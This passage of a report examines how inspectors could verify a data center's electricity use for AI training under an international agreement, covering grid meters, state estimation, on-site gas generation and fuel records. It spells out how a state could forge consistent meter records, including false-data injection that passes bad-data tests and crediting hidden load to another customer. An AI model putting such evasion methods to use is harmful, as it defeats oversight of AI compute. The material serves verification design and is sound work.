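Changes further along leave more evidence. If someone altered the stored readings for a 30-day month from 100 MW to 80 MW, the readings would add up to 57,600 MWh, but the meter's register would have advanced by 72,000 MWh. An inspector who had read the register in person at the start and end of the month would find 14,400 MWh missing from the stored readings. The register doesn't help if the utility has since replaced the meter, or if nobody outside the utility ever read it.

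Published statistics are the easiest records to change, but a state hiding one site has little need to change them. The figures cover a whole province or country, and a 100 MW site is too small to stand out in them.

Falsification is also easier if the state plans it in advance, because it can create a single false version during the run instead of finding and altering every true copy months later. An inspector can make late falsification even riskier by collecting copies early.

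### Hiding 100 MW

A false record has to agree with other records of the same electricity. Suppose a substation receives 500 MW and sends 100 MW to the data center and 400 MW to other customers, in a country whose grid supplies 50 GW on average. The state wants the records to show that the data center drew nothing.

| Level | True flow | The hidden 100 MW as a share | Plausible error in the balance |
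|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 500 MW | 20% | 4 MW, if the metering chain is off by 0.8% |
| Country | 50,000 MW | 0.2% | 150 MW, if losses are 3% and the estimate of them is off by a tenth |

Setting the data center's meter to zero leaves a gap of 100 MW at the substation, which is 25 times the plausible error. Even telemetry with an error of 5% would reveal it. To hide the gap, the state also has to lower the reading on the incoming line from 500 MW to 400 MW. But a larger substation at the other end of that line still records about 500 MW going out. If the state lowers that reading too, the gap moves one step closer to the power stations. Eventually the state has to account for the 100 MW somewhere, and it has three options.

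A state could reduce the recorded output of a power station. To hide the 90-day run, it would have to remove 216,000 MWh from the station's records and change the fuel records to match.

The state could record the missing power as a loss. National losses would rise from 3% to 3.2%, which nobody could dispute from the totals alone. But a loss of 100 MW out of 500 MW at this one substation would be absurd, so the state could spread the loss over the whole country. A 50 GW system has the equivalent of a hundred 500 MW substations, so each would need an extra loss of 1 MW, which is exactly the permitted error of a 0.2% meter on that flow. The lie would then be undetectable at any single substation, but the state would have to change the records at all hundred.

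The third option is to record the data center's power under another customer. If an aluminum smelter on the same substation uses 200 MW and the data center uses 100 MW, the state could record 300 MW for the smelter and nothing for the data center. Only the split between the two customers would be false, so the substation's totals would still balance, the power station's recorded output and fuel would be true, and national losses wouldn't change. This looks like by far the easiest forgery, and grid data alone would not expose it. The inspector would have to compare the smelter's electricity with its metal output, visit the site, or put a meter on one of the two connections. Spreading the 100 MW over all the other customers would be easier to detect, since their recorded use would rise by 25% and no longer match the bills they had kept.

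Payments are a good check on a company but a poor one on a state. If a private owner stopped paying the site's $4.6 million a month, the utility's accounts would show a shortfall. If the state both makes and receives the payments, it can send the money through a different ministry or not send it at all.

### Cross-border flows

A state has less control over records kept in neighboring countries. When two national grids connect, each side has an interest in how much power crosses the border, and the foreign utility keeps its own figures. If the state changed its recorded imports, they would no longer match the foreign utility's figures.

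A dispute in the Balkans shows how small an imbalance neighboring countries can notice. The grids of 25 countries, from Spain to Türkiye, run in step at 50 Hz. The frequency falls slightly when power stations supply less than customers use. *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reported that the frequency had averaged about 49.996 Hz since mid-January and that 113 GWh was missing by March 6. That is an average shortfall of about 94 MW over roughly 50 days, close to the draw of the example site.

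Some ovens and alarm clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains. A shortfall of 0.004 Hz for 50 days makes them almost six minutes slow, which matches the delay ENTSO-E described. ENTSO-E traced the imbalance to Serbia and Kosovo. According to The Irish Times' *European clocks lose time due to Kosovo-Serbia row*, Kosovo had used more electricity than it generated, and Serbia had not made up the difference as it was supposed to.

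The neighbors noticed because nobody had generated the missing power. If a state runs its own power stations harder to supply a hidden data center, there is no shortfall, so the frequency stays normal and the border meters show the agreed flows. Cross-border records can show an inspector that a state is taking power from its neighbors without accounting for it, but not how it uses the power it generates itself.

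### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators have to deal with wrong readings anyway, because meters fail and links drop out. They use a method called state estimation, which fits a model of the network to all the readings at once. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write a simplified version as:

z = Hx + e

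Here z is the list of meter readings and x is a list of unknown quantities that describe the state of the network. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any x, and e is the list of meter errors. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so the readings can contradict each other. The software finds the x that fits them best, written x̂, and gives more weight to accurate meters. It then checks how far the actual readings are from the ones the fit predicts, and reports bad data if:

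‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left side, called the residual, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The operator chooses the threshold τ to keep false alarms rare.

For example, the 500 MW substation has three meters and two unknowns (the data center's load and everyone else's). If we ignore losses and assume each meter has a typical error of 1 MW, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% is about 2.6 MW.

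| Case | Incoming line | Data center | Other customers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 500 MW | 100 MW | 400 MW | 0 |
| Data center's meter falsified | 500 MW | 0 | 400 MW | 58 MW |
| Incoming meter falsified as well | 400 MW | 0 | 400 MW | 0 |
| Load credited to other customers | 500 MW | 0 | 500 MW | 0 |

In the second row, the best fit is 467 MW coming in, 33 MW for the data center and 433 MW for the others. Each reading differs from the fit by 33 MW, so the test raises an alarm. In the last two rows, two meters are wrong by 100 MW each, but the readings still add up, so the test finds nothing.

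This works in any network the model describes. Choose any false change c to the unknowns and add Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

That is the same residual as before. If the true readings passed the test, so do the false ones, however large c is. Liu and colleagues showed that the existing bad-data tests for this type of model had the same weakness, because they all relied on bad readings not fitting the model.

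They simulated the attack on standard test networks with between 9 and 300 connection points. The largest had 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker had to falsify only ten of them to give one chosen unknown a false value. They also studied a looser version, in which the attacker uses the small errors the test normally tolerates to push the result further.

Liu and colleagues consider an attack by an intruder and acknowledge that it would be difficult. The intruder would need to know the current layout of the network, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only at the control center. The intruder would also need to alter meters inside protected substations or intercept their readings. Neither would be much of an obstacle for a state that runs the control center and has access to the substations.

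A state also faces other limits. The simulations use a linear approximation of the network that becomes inaccurate for large systems, although later work has begun to extend the attack to the full equations. Experienced operators might notice anomalies that the software missed. A state also needs true figures to run its grid safely. If its operators didn't know about a 100 MW load, they would schedule too little generation every hour. The state would therefore probably have to keep true records for its operators and false ones for the inspector, and the falsification would be exposed if someone stole a copy of the true records.

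By the same mathematics, a meter that the state cannot falsify rules out any change c that would alter its reading. If the inspector owns the meter on the incoming line, the forgery in the table's third row is impossible, but the one in the fourth row is still possible. If the inspector owns the data center's meter, both are impossible. A single trusted meter is therefore enough to protect the reading for a declared site, but an inspector searching for undeclared sites doesn't know where to put the meter. Ruling out every consistent forgery would require as many independent trusted readings as there are unknowns, or about 300 in the largest test network.

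### Copies that leave the country

The cheapest safeguard against later changes is to send the data abroad promptly. If a grid operator streamed synchrophasor readings from a declared site to a foreign archive every day, nobody in the country could later revise the archived copy. States might accept this more readily than other kinds of monitoring, since Scher and colleagues consider electricity data "generally less sensitive" than other intelligence sources. The archive would not protect against readings that were already false when sent.

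The holder also has to be independent. According to Fortune's *State Grid* (2026), the Chinese company owns or operates grid assets in Australia, Brazil, Chile, Italy, the Philippines and Portugal. An archive of Chinese data held by one of those businesses would be outside China but not independent of State Grid.

Digital signatures give similar protection with less data. The meter would use a secret key to attach a code to each reading, and anyone could later check that the reading and code still matched. This would expose changes made on the communications link or in the database, but not a meter that received the wrong current, because the meter would sign the false reading. Scher and Thiergart raise a related problem for AI chips that report their own location. Someone who extracts a chip's key can fake its location. A state that made the meters or kept their keys could sign a new history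 at any time. Giving the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each day's readings at the end of that day would help, since a new history would no longer match the fingerprints.

### Dating a recording by its frequency

Grid frequency offers an unusual check because anyone with a power socket can record it. It drifts slightly all the time as supply and demand change. The drift looks the same everywhere on one connected grid and doesn't repeat regularly. Forensic investigators use the drift to date audio and video recordings that have picked up the hum of the mains.

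In *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how reliably grid frequency can show when a recording was made. An investigator extracts the frequency from the recording and compares it with a reference archive at each possible start time, choosing the one with the smallest average squared difference. A week of reference data at one value a second contains about 600,000 possible start times, so a clip of one or two minutes resembled many other parts of the week. Earlier researchers had mostly settled on a minimum of ten minutes. Hua and colleagues found that the length of the recording mattered most, provided it wasn't too noisy, followed by the length of the archive.

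Independent archives of grid frequency already exist. The FNET network collects timestamped frequency data across North America. Hua and colleagues, who work in Wuhan, recorded the Central China grid's frequency for about three years with a small transformer and a computer plugged into an ordinary socket. An embassy could do the same without the grid company's help.

An inspector could use the method to test a fast recording. If the operator hands over 30 minutes of synchrophasor data dated March 14, the inspector can compare its frequency with an independent archive. A match with March 14 would be good evidence that the voltage signal came from that grid at that time, while a match with March 20 would prove that the date was wrong.

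A frequency match would not show how much power the site used. The frequency comes from the voltage, which all customers share, while the load depends mainly on the current. A forger could keep the genuine voltage and halve every current reading. The calculated power would fall by half, and the frequency would still match. If a 100 MW site stopped suddenly, the frequency of the whole grid would rise very slightly, but it would rise just as much if any other load of that size switched off. Billing records don't contain a waveform, so frequency matching can't date them.

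Claims that the signal is hard to fake deserve some caution too. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls these traces "virtually impossible to forge", in a passage about audio and video. But researchers have studied how to defeat the method, and *Robust ENF Estimation Based on Harmonic Enhancement and Maximum Weight Clique* (2020) cites a paper on "anti-forensics" for it. A state also has an advantage over an ordinary forger because it can copy from its own complete archive of the grid's frequency.

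### Meters that belong to the inspector

A meter that the inspector owns, with its own current and voltage transformers, avoids most of these problems. It measures the site's actual load, and the inspector can compare its readings with the utility's records for the same hours. A lasting difference of more than about 1% would need an explanation. If the two agreed for a year, the inspector would have somewhat more reason to trust the utility's older records, though the state could have stopped falsifying them only when the meter was installed.

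Both sides would have to trust the device. The site's owner would worry that it collected more than power readings, and the inspector would worry that somebody had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues want extensive vetting of any sensors used for verification, and they list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems. They expect states could get around such devices until that work makes substantial progress. A single meter at the grid connection is simpler than sensors close to the chips, because high-voltage metering is mature technology, but it still needs seals, cameras or regular visits.

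The state could leave the meter alone and bring in unmetered power through a second cable, but this would be hard to hide at a 100 MW site. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried transmission lines, so the second cable would probably be overhead and visible in satellite images.

Satellite images also provide a rough check on the load. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a 10 MW site needs large water-cooled chiller plants or arrays of cooling towers, which look odd next to such a small building. A site with enough cooling for 100 MW but a meter record of 10 MW would warrant a visit. The images can't show how heavily the equipment was used in a particular month, so they are better at exposing a large site reported as tiny than a busy site reported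 as idle. An outside state can collect them without anyone's permission, which is a great advantage.

### The Urals power network

Intelligence agencies have estimated a hostile state's electricity use before. The CIA's work on Soviet uranium is a better precedent than the one Wasil and colleagues cite, in which economists compared China's energy use with its reported growth. The economists assumed the energy figures were reliable and used them to question the growth figures, so they didn't test whether the energy figures were true.

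*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA estimated the power supply of secret atomic plants in the Urals. The plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses enormous amounts of electricity, and its output was proportional to the power it consumed. The Soviet government classified all information about the regional grid and censored what engineers published. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once run the control room for Boston's electricity, found a photograph of the Urals control room in a popular Soviet magazine. It showed a large wall diagram of the power stations, lines and substations, on which the censors had taped over the names and meters.

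Reeves recognized one station because he had seen in a trade journal how its transmission lines connected, and he worked outward from there. By his count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Cameras on high-altitude balloons had also photographed the paths cleared through the forest for power lines.

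Reeves caught one misleading record by checking a distance. According to an official anniversary book, a new high-voltage line ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. Whoever approved the text had left in the line's true length, which contradicted the stated destination.

In April 1959 Reeves put the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and Lowenhaupt reports that the images showed the estimate was only about 10% too high. This check was also an estimate, based on the electrical equipment visible in the photographs, because nobody outside the Soviet Union had the meter readings.

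Reeves estimated the plant's power use from physical equipment and small inconsistencies between documents, even though the state controlled every utility, meter and publication in the region. But the Soviet government withheld figures rather than inventing them, so the case doesn't show how he would have fared against a complete set of forged readings. The plant was also very large. Its 1,000 MW was around 15% of the area's generating capacity, which a CIA photographic study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, put at about 6,500 MW. Reeves's margin of error was 150 MW, which is more than the entire load of a 100 MW data center.

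The number of people needed to falsify records is a weaker safeguard than it might seem. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin, 2004) describes ten closed Soviet cities that appeared on no maps, where security services censored the mail and controlled all travel. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at a single site in late 1947. The government moved its first plutonium complex to a lakeside to avoid using cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed the site. Falsifying one data center's electricity records would take far fewer people and much less effort.

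Knowing the power supply was also not enough to estimate output. By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the Soviet diffusion plants, but was very unsure how efficiently they used it and so how much uranium they produced. It had also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, a more advanced way to enrich uranium. Soviet engineers had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964, the same year a US intelligence estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. The industrial plant was at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had worked out five years earlier. An inspector with accurate meter readings could make the same mistake about a data center whose owner had secretly installed more efficient chips.

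## What on-site generation hides and what it leaves behind

A billing meter records only the power that passes through it. If the 100 MW example site runs 60 MW of its own gas turbines, the meter shows only 40 MW. If the site has no grid connection, it has no billing meter. But a power plant usually leaves other records, because gas companies meter the fuel they sell, and regulators issue permits and collect reports. For a gas-fired site, these records can show roughly how much electricity the site made and often the day it started. They can't show restarts or other short interruptions, so they are a weaker check on an operator's log than quarter-hour meter readings.

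### How the meter reading changes

The reading at the grid connection follows from a simple identity:

M = L − G + C − D

M is the power the site takes from the grid, L is its total load, G is the output of its own generators, C is the power going into its batteries and D is the power coming out of them. If M is negative, the site is sending power to the grid.

On-site generation can hide when a training run started as well as how much power it used. Suppose the example site idles at 30 MW on grid power. When the run begins, the load rises to 100 MW, and the operator starts turbines that supply 60 MW. The meter reading rises to only 40 MW, which a batch of new servers could explain. If the run later stops for 12 hours and turbine output falls with the load, the reading drops by 10 MW instead of 70 MW.

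Batteries alone hide much less, because they have to take in at least as much energy as they give out. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a 678 MWh battery planned for a Meta data center in Bowling Green, Ohio. It could supply 60 MW for about 11 hours, enough to move some of a site's grid demand from the afternoon to the night, or to smooth out the one-second training pulse. Over a month, though, the billing meter would still record all the energy the site used, plus the battery's losses.

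On-site generation also weakens the evidence from low grid-meter readings, because they put no upper limit on a site's total power use unless the inspector knows how much generating capacity the site has. If the site took 86,400 MWh from the grid in 90 days and has 60 MW of turbines, it can't have used more than 216,000 MWh, even with the turbines at full power throughout.

### Backup generators

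Most data centers have diesel generators for power cuts. The Breathe Project gives an estimate of 55 GW for their total capacity at US data centers. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that by the end of 2025, Virginia alone had permitted more than 10,500 units with a total capacity of 27 GW. Batteries near the servers carry the load until the engines start. The utility's meter doesn't measure what the generators produce, so it shows only a fall in demand when they run.

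In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load disappeared from the eastern US grid within seconds of a transmission fault. A drop like this could mean that the computers stopped running or that the sites kept them running on backup power.

*Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that readings at the grid connection may not distinguish a switch to backup power from a drop in computing load. The example site draws 80 MW from the grid if a fifth of its load switches to backup, or if everything stays connected but the computing load falls by a fifth. In the paper's simplest model, the voltage and current at the connection are identical in both cases once the site has settled.

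A fast recorder might distinguish a switch to backup power from a drop in computing in the first moments. Protective equipment can cut the current very quickly, while the effect of a change in computing has to pass through the servers' power supplies. In some of the simulation models that Alalem Albustami and colleagues examined, more than 99% of the current remaining after a complete switch to backup was reactive, meaning that it flowed back and forth without delivering energy. After a drop in computing, 28 to 45% was reactive. A partial switch left no such clear sign.

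They propose combining the connection readings with computing-load data from a source that keeps working after a switch to backup. This would help a utility find out why the load dropped, but it would help an inspector less because the data would normally come from the operator.

The same ambiguity affects billing records. If the example site ran on diesel for six hours, the utility would record 24 quarter-hour readings near zero, and the inspector could mistake this for an interruption in the training run. The utility's log of grid disturbances and the engines' records would help. US air rules generally require emergency engines to have an hour meter that can't be reset. An inspector who read the meters before and after a claimed shutdown could tell how long each engine had run.

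Fuel limits how long a data center can run on its backup generators. According to Latitude Media, data centers can run for up to 96 hours on the diesel they store. In that time, the example site would use 9,600 MWh, less than 5% of the energy needed for the 90-day run. The whole run would take about 370,000 barrels of diesel, or roughly 22 tanker trucks a day. An operator could therefore use backup generators to keep computing for a few days after a supposed shutdown, but powering an entire run with them would be conspicuous.

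### Turbines and fuel cells beside the grid

Some developers now generate their main supply on site because a grid connection takes so long, up to seven years in part of Virginia. Thomas, who runs the research company Cleanview, found 59 US data centers planning about 90 GW of their own generation. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026:

- xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, in and near Memphis, had 1,498 MW of gas turbines.
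- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 360 MW from ten turbines, which the developer Crusoe completed in January.
- A Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, had 132 MW.

Other counts of operating capacity are similar. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 2 GW in March, and S&P Global reports six data centers using about 1 GW.

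Counts of future capacity vary much more. Martos (2026), writing for Global Energy Monitor, counts 189 GW of US gas plants in development to power data centers directly, including 16.9 GW under construction. Thomas puts only 1.1 GW under construction. The figures differ partly because Martos also includes dedicated plants that aren't behind the data center's meter. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of new US data-center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36% of the capacity added. If that is right, billing meters would miss some or all of the power at a large share of new sites.

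Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware at Abilene uses 824 MW. Adding 30% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 1,070 MW. The site's ten turbines have enough capacity to supply about a third of that, which a utility meter could fail to record. Their actual output may be lower, because developers install spare units in case one fails.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle and its partners plan up to 2.45 GW of them at a Stargate site in New Mexico. A fuel cell affects the billing meter in the same way as a turbine of the same output.

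Local rules and the connection agreement determine whether anyone outside the site meters the generators. The same issue arose at industrial plants long before it did at data centers. The chemical company Eastman, for example, told federal regulators that its site in Kingsport, Tennessee, has 194 MW of its own generation.

Eastman made that statement in a case about PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's rules allowed customers to subtract the power they generated on site from the load used to calculate their transmission charges. PJM also left the subtracted load out of its planning, although it had to supply that load if the customers' generators failed.

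FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, caps what a customer can subtract at 50 MW per location. The example site could subtract 50 MW of the 60 MW its turbines supply, and the remaining 10 MW would count toward its transmission service. Some existing customers keep the old terms, and others have a three-year transition. Backup generation doesn't count toward the cap.

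The 50 MW cap still allows enough power to run about 38,000 H100s, at 1.3 kW each. FERC acknowledged a concern that developers might respond by building smaller sites with smaller generators.

FERC's order notes that PJM requires an individual meter on any generator above 10 MW. A typical 35 MW mobile turbine would exceed that threshold, but a 2 MW gas engine would not, even though a large site may have hundreds of them. Martos counts 45 GW of engines in development for data centers, more than three times as much as six months earlier.

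### Sharing a power plant's connection

A data center can also sit beside a power plant and share its grid connection. JD Supra's *FERC's PJM Co-Location Order* gives the example of a 1,000 MW plant that supplies a 900 MW data center and whose owner asks for the right to send only the remaining 100 MW to the grid.

A meter at the shared connection records the difference between the plant's output and the data center's load. If it shows 100 MW flowing out, a 1,000 MW plant could be running at full power with the data center drawing 900 MW, or at 100 MW with the data center switched off. To tell which, the inspector needs either the plant's output or the data center's load. The plant's output is often easier to get, because a plant that sells power to the market normally has meters that the grid operator relies on.

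FERC's order also creates three new transmission services for customers that can limit how much they take from the grid. One is temporary, for customers waiting for network upgrades. The other two let a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power, one with firm supply and the other with interruptible supply. If the example site reserved 40 MW, that would be a clue that it expected to generate the rest itself.

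A customer that exceeds its reservation in any five-minute interval pays a penalty for that hour. Billing at this resolution would give an inspector three times as many readings as a quarter-hour meter. But the readings cover only what the site takes from the grid, so they don't show its total load.

PJM also proposed its own requirements for metering these sites and sending live readings to its control room. FERC found them too vague and told PJM to file a more detailed version within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, FERC issued six more orders the same day requiring grid operators to address shared connections and behind-the-meter generation in their rules.

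### Sites with no grid connection

Several large projects are planned to run without the grid, at least at first. Meta's 400 MW of gas generation in New Albany, Ohio, has no grid connection, and Thomas expected it to enter service by the third quarter of 2026. Meta's El Paso data center will have 813 small generators totaling 366 MW and will stay off the grid for five years. There would be no utility connection at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, planned at 2 GW in its first phase, or at the Joule campus in Utah, which has a 4 GW order for gas engines.

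For such a site, the inspector has no billing meter, settlement account or control-room reading to ask for. NERC's draft recorder standard wouldn't apply either, because it covers loads connected to the high-voltage grid.

Someone may still meter the electricity for commercial reasons. The pipeline company Williams is building the New Albany plants for Meta and has a ten-year energy service agreement with Meta in Bowling Green. If a supplier charges by the megawatt-hour, the supplier and customer have opposing interests in the meter reading, as a utility and its customer do. This check against misreporting is weaker if the customer pays a fixed fee for the plant, and it disappears if one company owns both the generators and the chips.

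Grid data would also reveal little about undeclared computing at factories that generate their own power. Parshall estimates that about fifty US industrial sites are large enough to hide 20,000 H100s, and that about half of them generate their own power.

### The records a gas plant leaves

S&P Global reports that more than 80% of the on-site generation announced for North American data centers would use natural gas. A gas plant normally leaves several records outside the site.

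| Record | Time resolution | Which plants it covers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas deliveries | Often hourly at the meter; interstate pipelines also post daily scheduled amounts | Any site that buys gas by pipeline | Gas utility or pipeline company |
| Emissions monitoring reports | One hour | Generally, generators above 25 MW that sell electricity | The EPA, which publishes them |
| EIA-923 generation and fuel reports | One month for a sample of plants, one year for the rest | 1 MW or more, with a grid connection | The Energy Information Administration |
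| EIA-923 gas purchases, by supplier | Same as above | Generally 200 MW or more, with a grid connection | The Energy Information Administration |
| Air permit | None; it lists equipment and limits | Depends on the state and on expected emissions | State or local air regulator |
| Equipment orders | Order and delivery dates | No general reporting rule | Manufacturer and buyer |

The gas bill is the closest substitute for an electricity bill, since the supplier owns the meter and relies on it for payment. An inspector should ask for energy delivered as well as volume, because the energy in a given volume of gas varies. The Energy Information Administration gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 million British thermal units per thousand cubic feet.

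Hourly emissions data can show when a plant ran more precisely than most public records can. Some plants measure the gases in the exhaust stack, while many gas plants may instead calculate their carbon dioxide from metered fuel. The 25 MW threshold for reporting applies to each generating unit, so a 60 MW plant could be covered if it uses two large turbines but not if it uses thirty small engines. A plant that supplies only its owner may also be exempt because it doesn't sell electricity.

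The EIA-923 report gives both the fuel a plant used and the electricity it generated, so an inspector can calculate the plant's efficiency. Plants in the monthly sample report by the end of the following month, while the others report early the next year. The rules cover even a 1 MW generator if its site can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it, but they exempt a 2 GW campus that has no grid connection.

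Air permits can show what generators a site is allowed to install, but not whether they ran. Thomas found that permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out, which can give the inspector the missing upper limit on a site's own generation. He then used satellite images to check construction progress, and counted 18 of 32 planned engines in place at an Ohio site in May. Permits alone would overstate installed capacity, since 36% of the generation in his list was permitted but not yet under construction.

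The federal government is trying to collect these permits in one place. EIA's *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026) says that the agency's census of US generators may be missing several hundred to more than a thousand backup units. EIA asked 56 state and territorial air-permit offices for their records and said it might publish results that identify individual facilities. Permitted hours and hour-meter readings would still have to come from local regulators or the site.

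Equipment orders are an early sign of on-site generation, but the time between order and operation varies widely. Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines for Abilene in December 2024 and completed them about 13 months later. At Colossus, mobile generators began arriving in June 2024, and the first chips had power by early September. Public information about orders is also incomplete. Martos found that more than half of gas projects tied to data centers did not name a manufacturer.

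In March 2026, EIA began voluntary pilot surveys of data centers, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). The pilots include questions about on-site generation, and EIA plans a mandatory national survey. The answers would come from the operators, like the on-site generation figures that NERC wants grid planners to collect and those that California now requires.

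### A 90-day run on 60 MW of turbines

Suppose the example site takes 40 MW from the grid and generates 60 MW from gas throughout the run. A turbine's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. With a heat rate of 9,000 Btu, the calculation is:

1. Over 2,160 hours, the turbines generate 129,600 MWh.
2. At 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, they use about 1.17 trillion Btu of fuel.
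3. At 1,036 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 1.1 billion cubic feet of gas.
4. At 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, they emit about 62,000 tonnes.

An inspector would have to work in the other direction, from the gas bill to the electricity, which is less certain because heat rates differ between plants. An efficient plant that reuses its exhaust heat might need 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, and a small or old turbine 11,000. The same gas could therefore have produced from 106,000 to 167,000 MWh, an average of 49 to 77 MW. Adding the 40 MW from the grid gives a total load of 89 to 117 MW.

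The turbine's model and test results would narrow that range considerably. Even without them, the uncertainty is much smaller than the elevenfold range in converting energy into computing. Carbon dioxide records don't show the heat rate, because emissions depend on the fuel burned and not on how much electricity it produced.

Gas records can also help date the run. When the turbines start, daily deliveries rise from almost nothing to about 12.5 million cubic feet. That dates the start to the day, even though the billing meter might show a rise of only 10 MW. Hourly emissions reports could narrow it to the hour, because carbon dioxide emissions would rise to about 29 tonnes an hour.

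Longer interruptions may also show up in the gas deliveries. A 12-hour outage that halved the turbines' output would cut the day's gas use by about a quarter. A ten-minute restart would reduce the day's 1,440 MWh of generation by at most 10 MWh, or 0.7%, and a change in the turbines' efficiency could easily hide a drop that small. Checkpoints and the iteration cadence would leave no usable trace in the deliveries.

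A monthly EIA-923 figure is much less detailed. If the run began on the eleventh day of a 30-day month, the turbines would generate 28,800 MWh that month, the same as if they had run at a steady 40 MW all month. If the plant reported only once a year, the run's 129,600 MWh would look like a steady output of about 15 MW.

None of these records shows that the electricity went to computers. The operator may have sold it to the grid, or run the turbines to test them. The inspector therefore also needs readings from a meter at the grid connection that records power flowing in both directions. If the site has no grid connection, it can't sell electricity to the grid, so the gas record alone is better evidence of the site's load.

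A state that can falsify electricity records could also falsify these, though it would have more figures to keep consistent.

### Nuclear power, solar and private fuel

A nuclear plant has no gas deliveries or carbon dioxide emissions to track. It typically refuels every 18 to 24 months, so fuel purchase records can't be used to tell when a 90-day run took place. The US nuclear regulator publishes each commercial reactor's power level every day, but a reactor may operate at full power whether or not a data center is using its electricity.

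The grid connection is more informative. If a 1,000 MW reactor stays at full power while the amount it sends to the grid falls from 1,000 MW to 100 MW, something on site is using the other 900 MW. The inspector should therefore ask for the reactor's output and its exports over the same hours. This check would not work for a reactor with no grid connection, but data centers do not use such reactors yet. Fermi America, for example, has announced four reactors for its Texas campus, but Thomas reports that they are years from even receiving permits.

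Solar panels with batteries leave no fuel record, but they need a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a steady 100 MW load needs at least 400 MW of panels, covering roughly ten square kilometers. The site would also need around 1,600 MWh of batteries to get through the night. An inspector could measure the panels from satellite images and use weather records to estimate the most energy they could have produced. The site may have used less than that, because an operator can leave solar power unused.

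Gas is harder to trace when a company owns the wells, because it could pipe the gas directly to its turbines with no outside supplier to meter or bill it. Many planned sites are in gas-producing regions, and Thomas reports that producers in the Marcellus Shale, in and around Pennsylvania, increasingly want to serve nearby data centers directly. The well owner may still have to report production, usually monthly, for taxes or royalties. But one well or field may supply several customers, and the site's owner may be the one filing the report. The exhaust, the size of the plant and a meter on the fuel line would give the inspector better evidence.

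### Metering the generators

An agreement could restore much of the missing evidence by requiring meters on each source of power. With readings for grid imports, generation and battery flows, the inspector can calculate the load:

L = M + G − C + D

If the grid and generator meters at the example site each had an error of up to 0.8%, they could be off by at most 0.32 MW on 40 MW and 0.48 MW on 60 MW. That totals 0.8 MW, the same as for a single meter with that percentage error measuring the full 100 MW. The meters would need synchronized clocks and the same recording interval, or a battery switching from charging to discharging could look like a change in the load.

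At El Paso, the inspector could meter the 813 generators in groups, where their cables join, rather than one by one. The inspector could also meter the supply to the computer buildings, which would measure the load whatever the source of power. That meter would miss any generator connected between it and the computers, so it would be better to use both methods and compare the results.

Someone other than the operator should own the meters. A utility could own them at a site with a grid connection. At a site without one, the inspector or an independent supplier would have to. The agreement would need to require this before a run begins.

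An inspector can also check generator meters against gas meters. In the 90-day example, the turbines use 1.17 trillion Btu to generate 129,600 MWh, a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. If the operator also ran a 30 MW generator on the same gas line without the inspector's knowledge, gas use would rise by half. The apparent heat rate would then be 13,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, far higher than a turbine of that type should need, and the inspector would have good reason to look for another generator.
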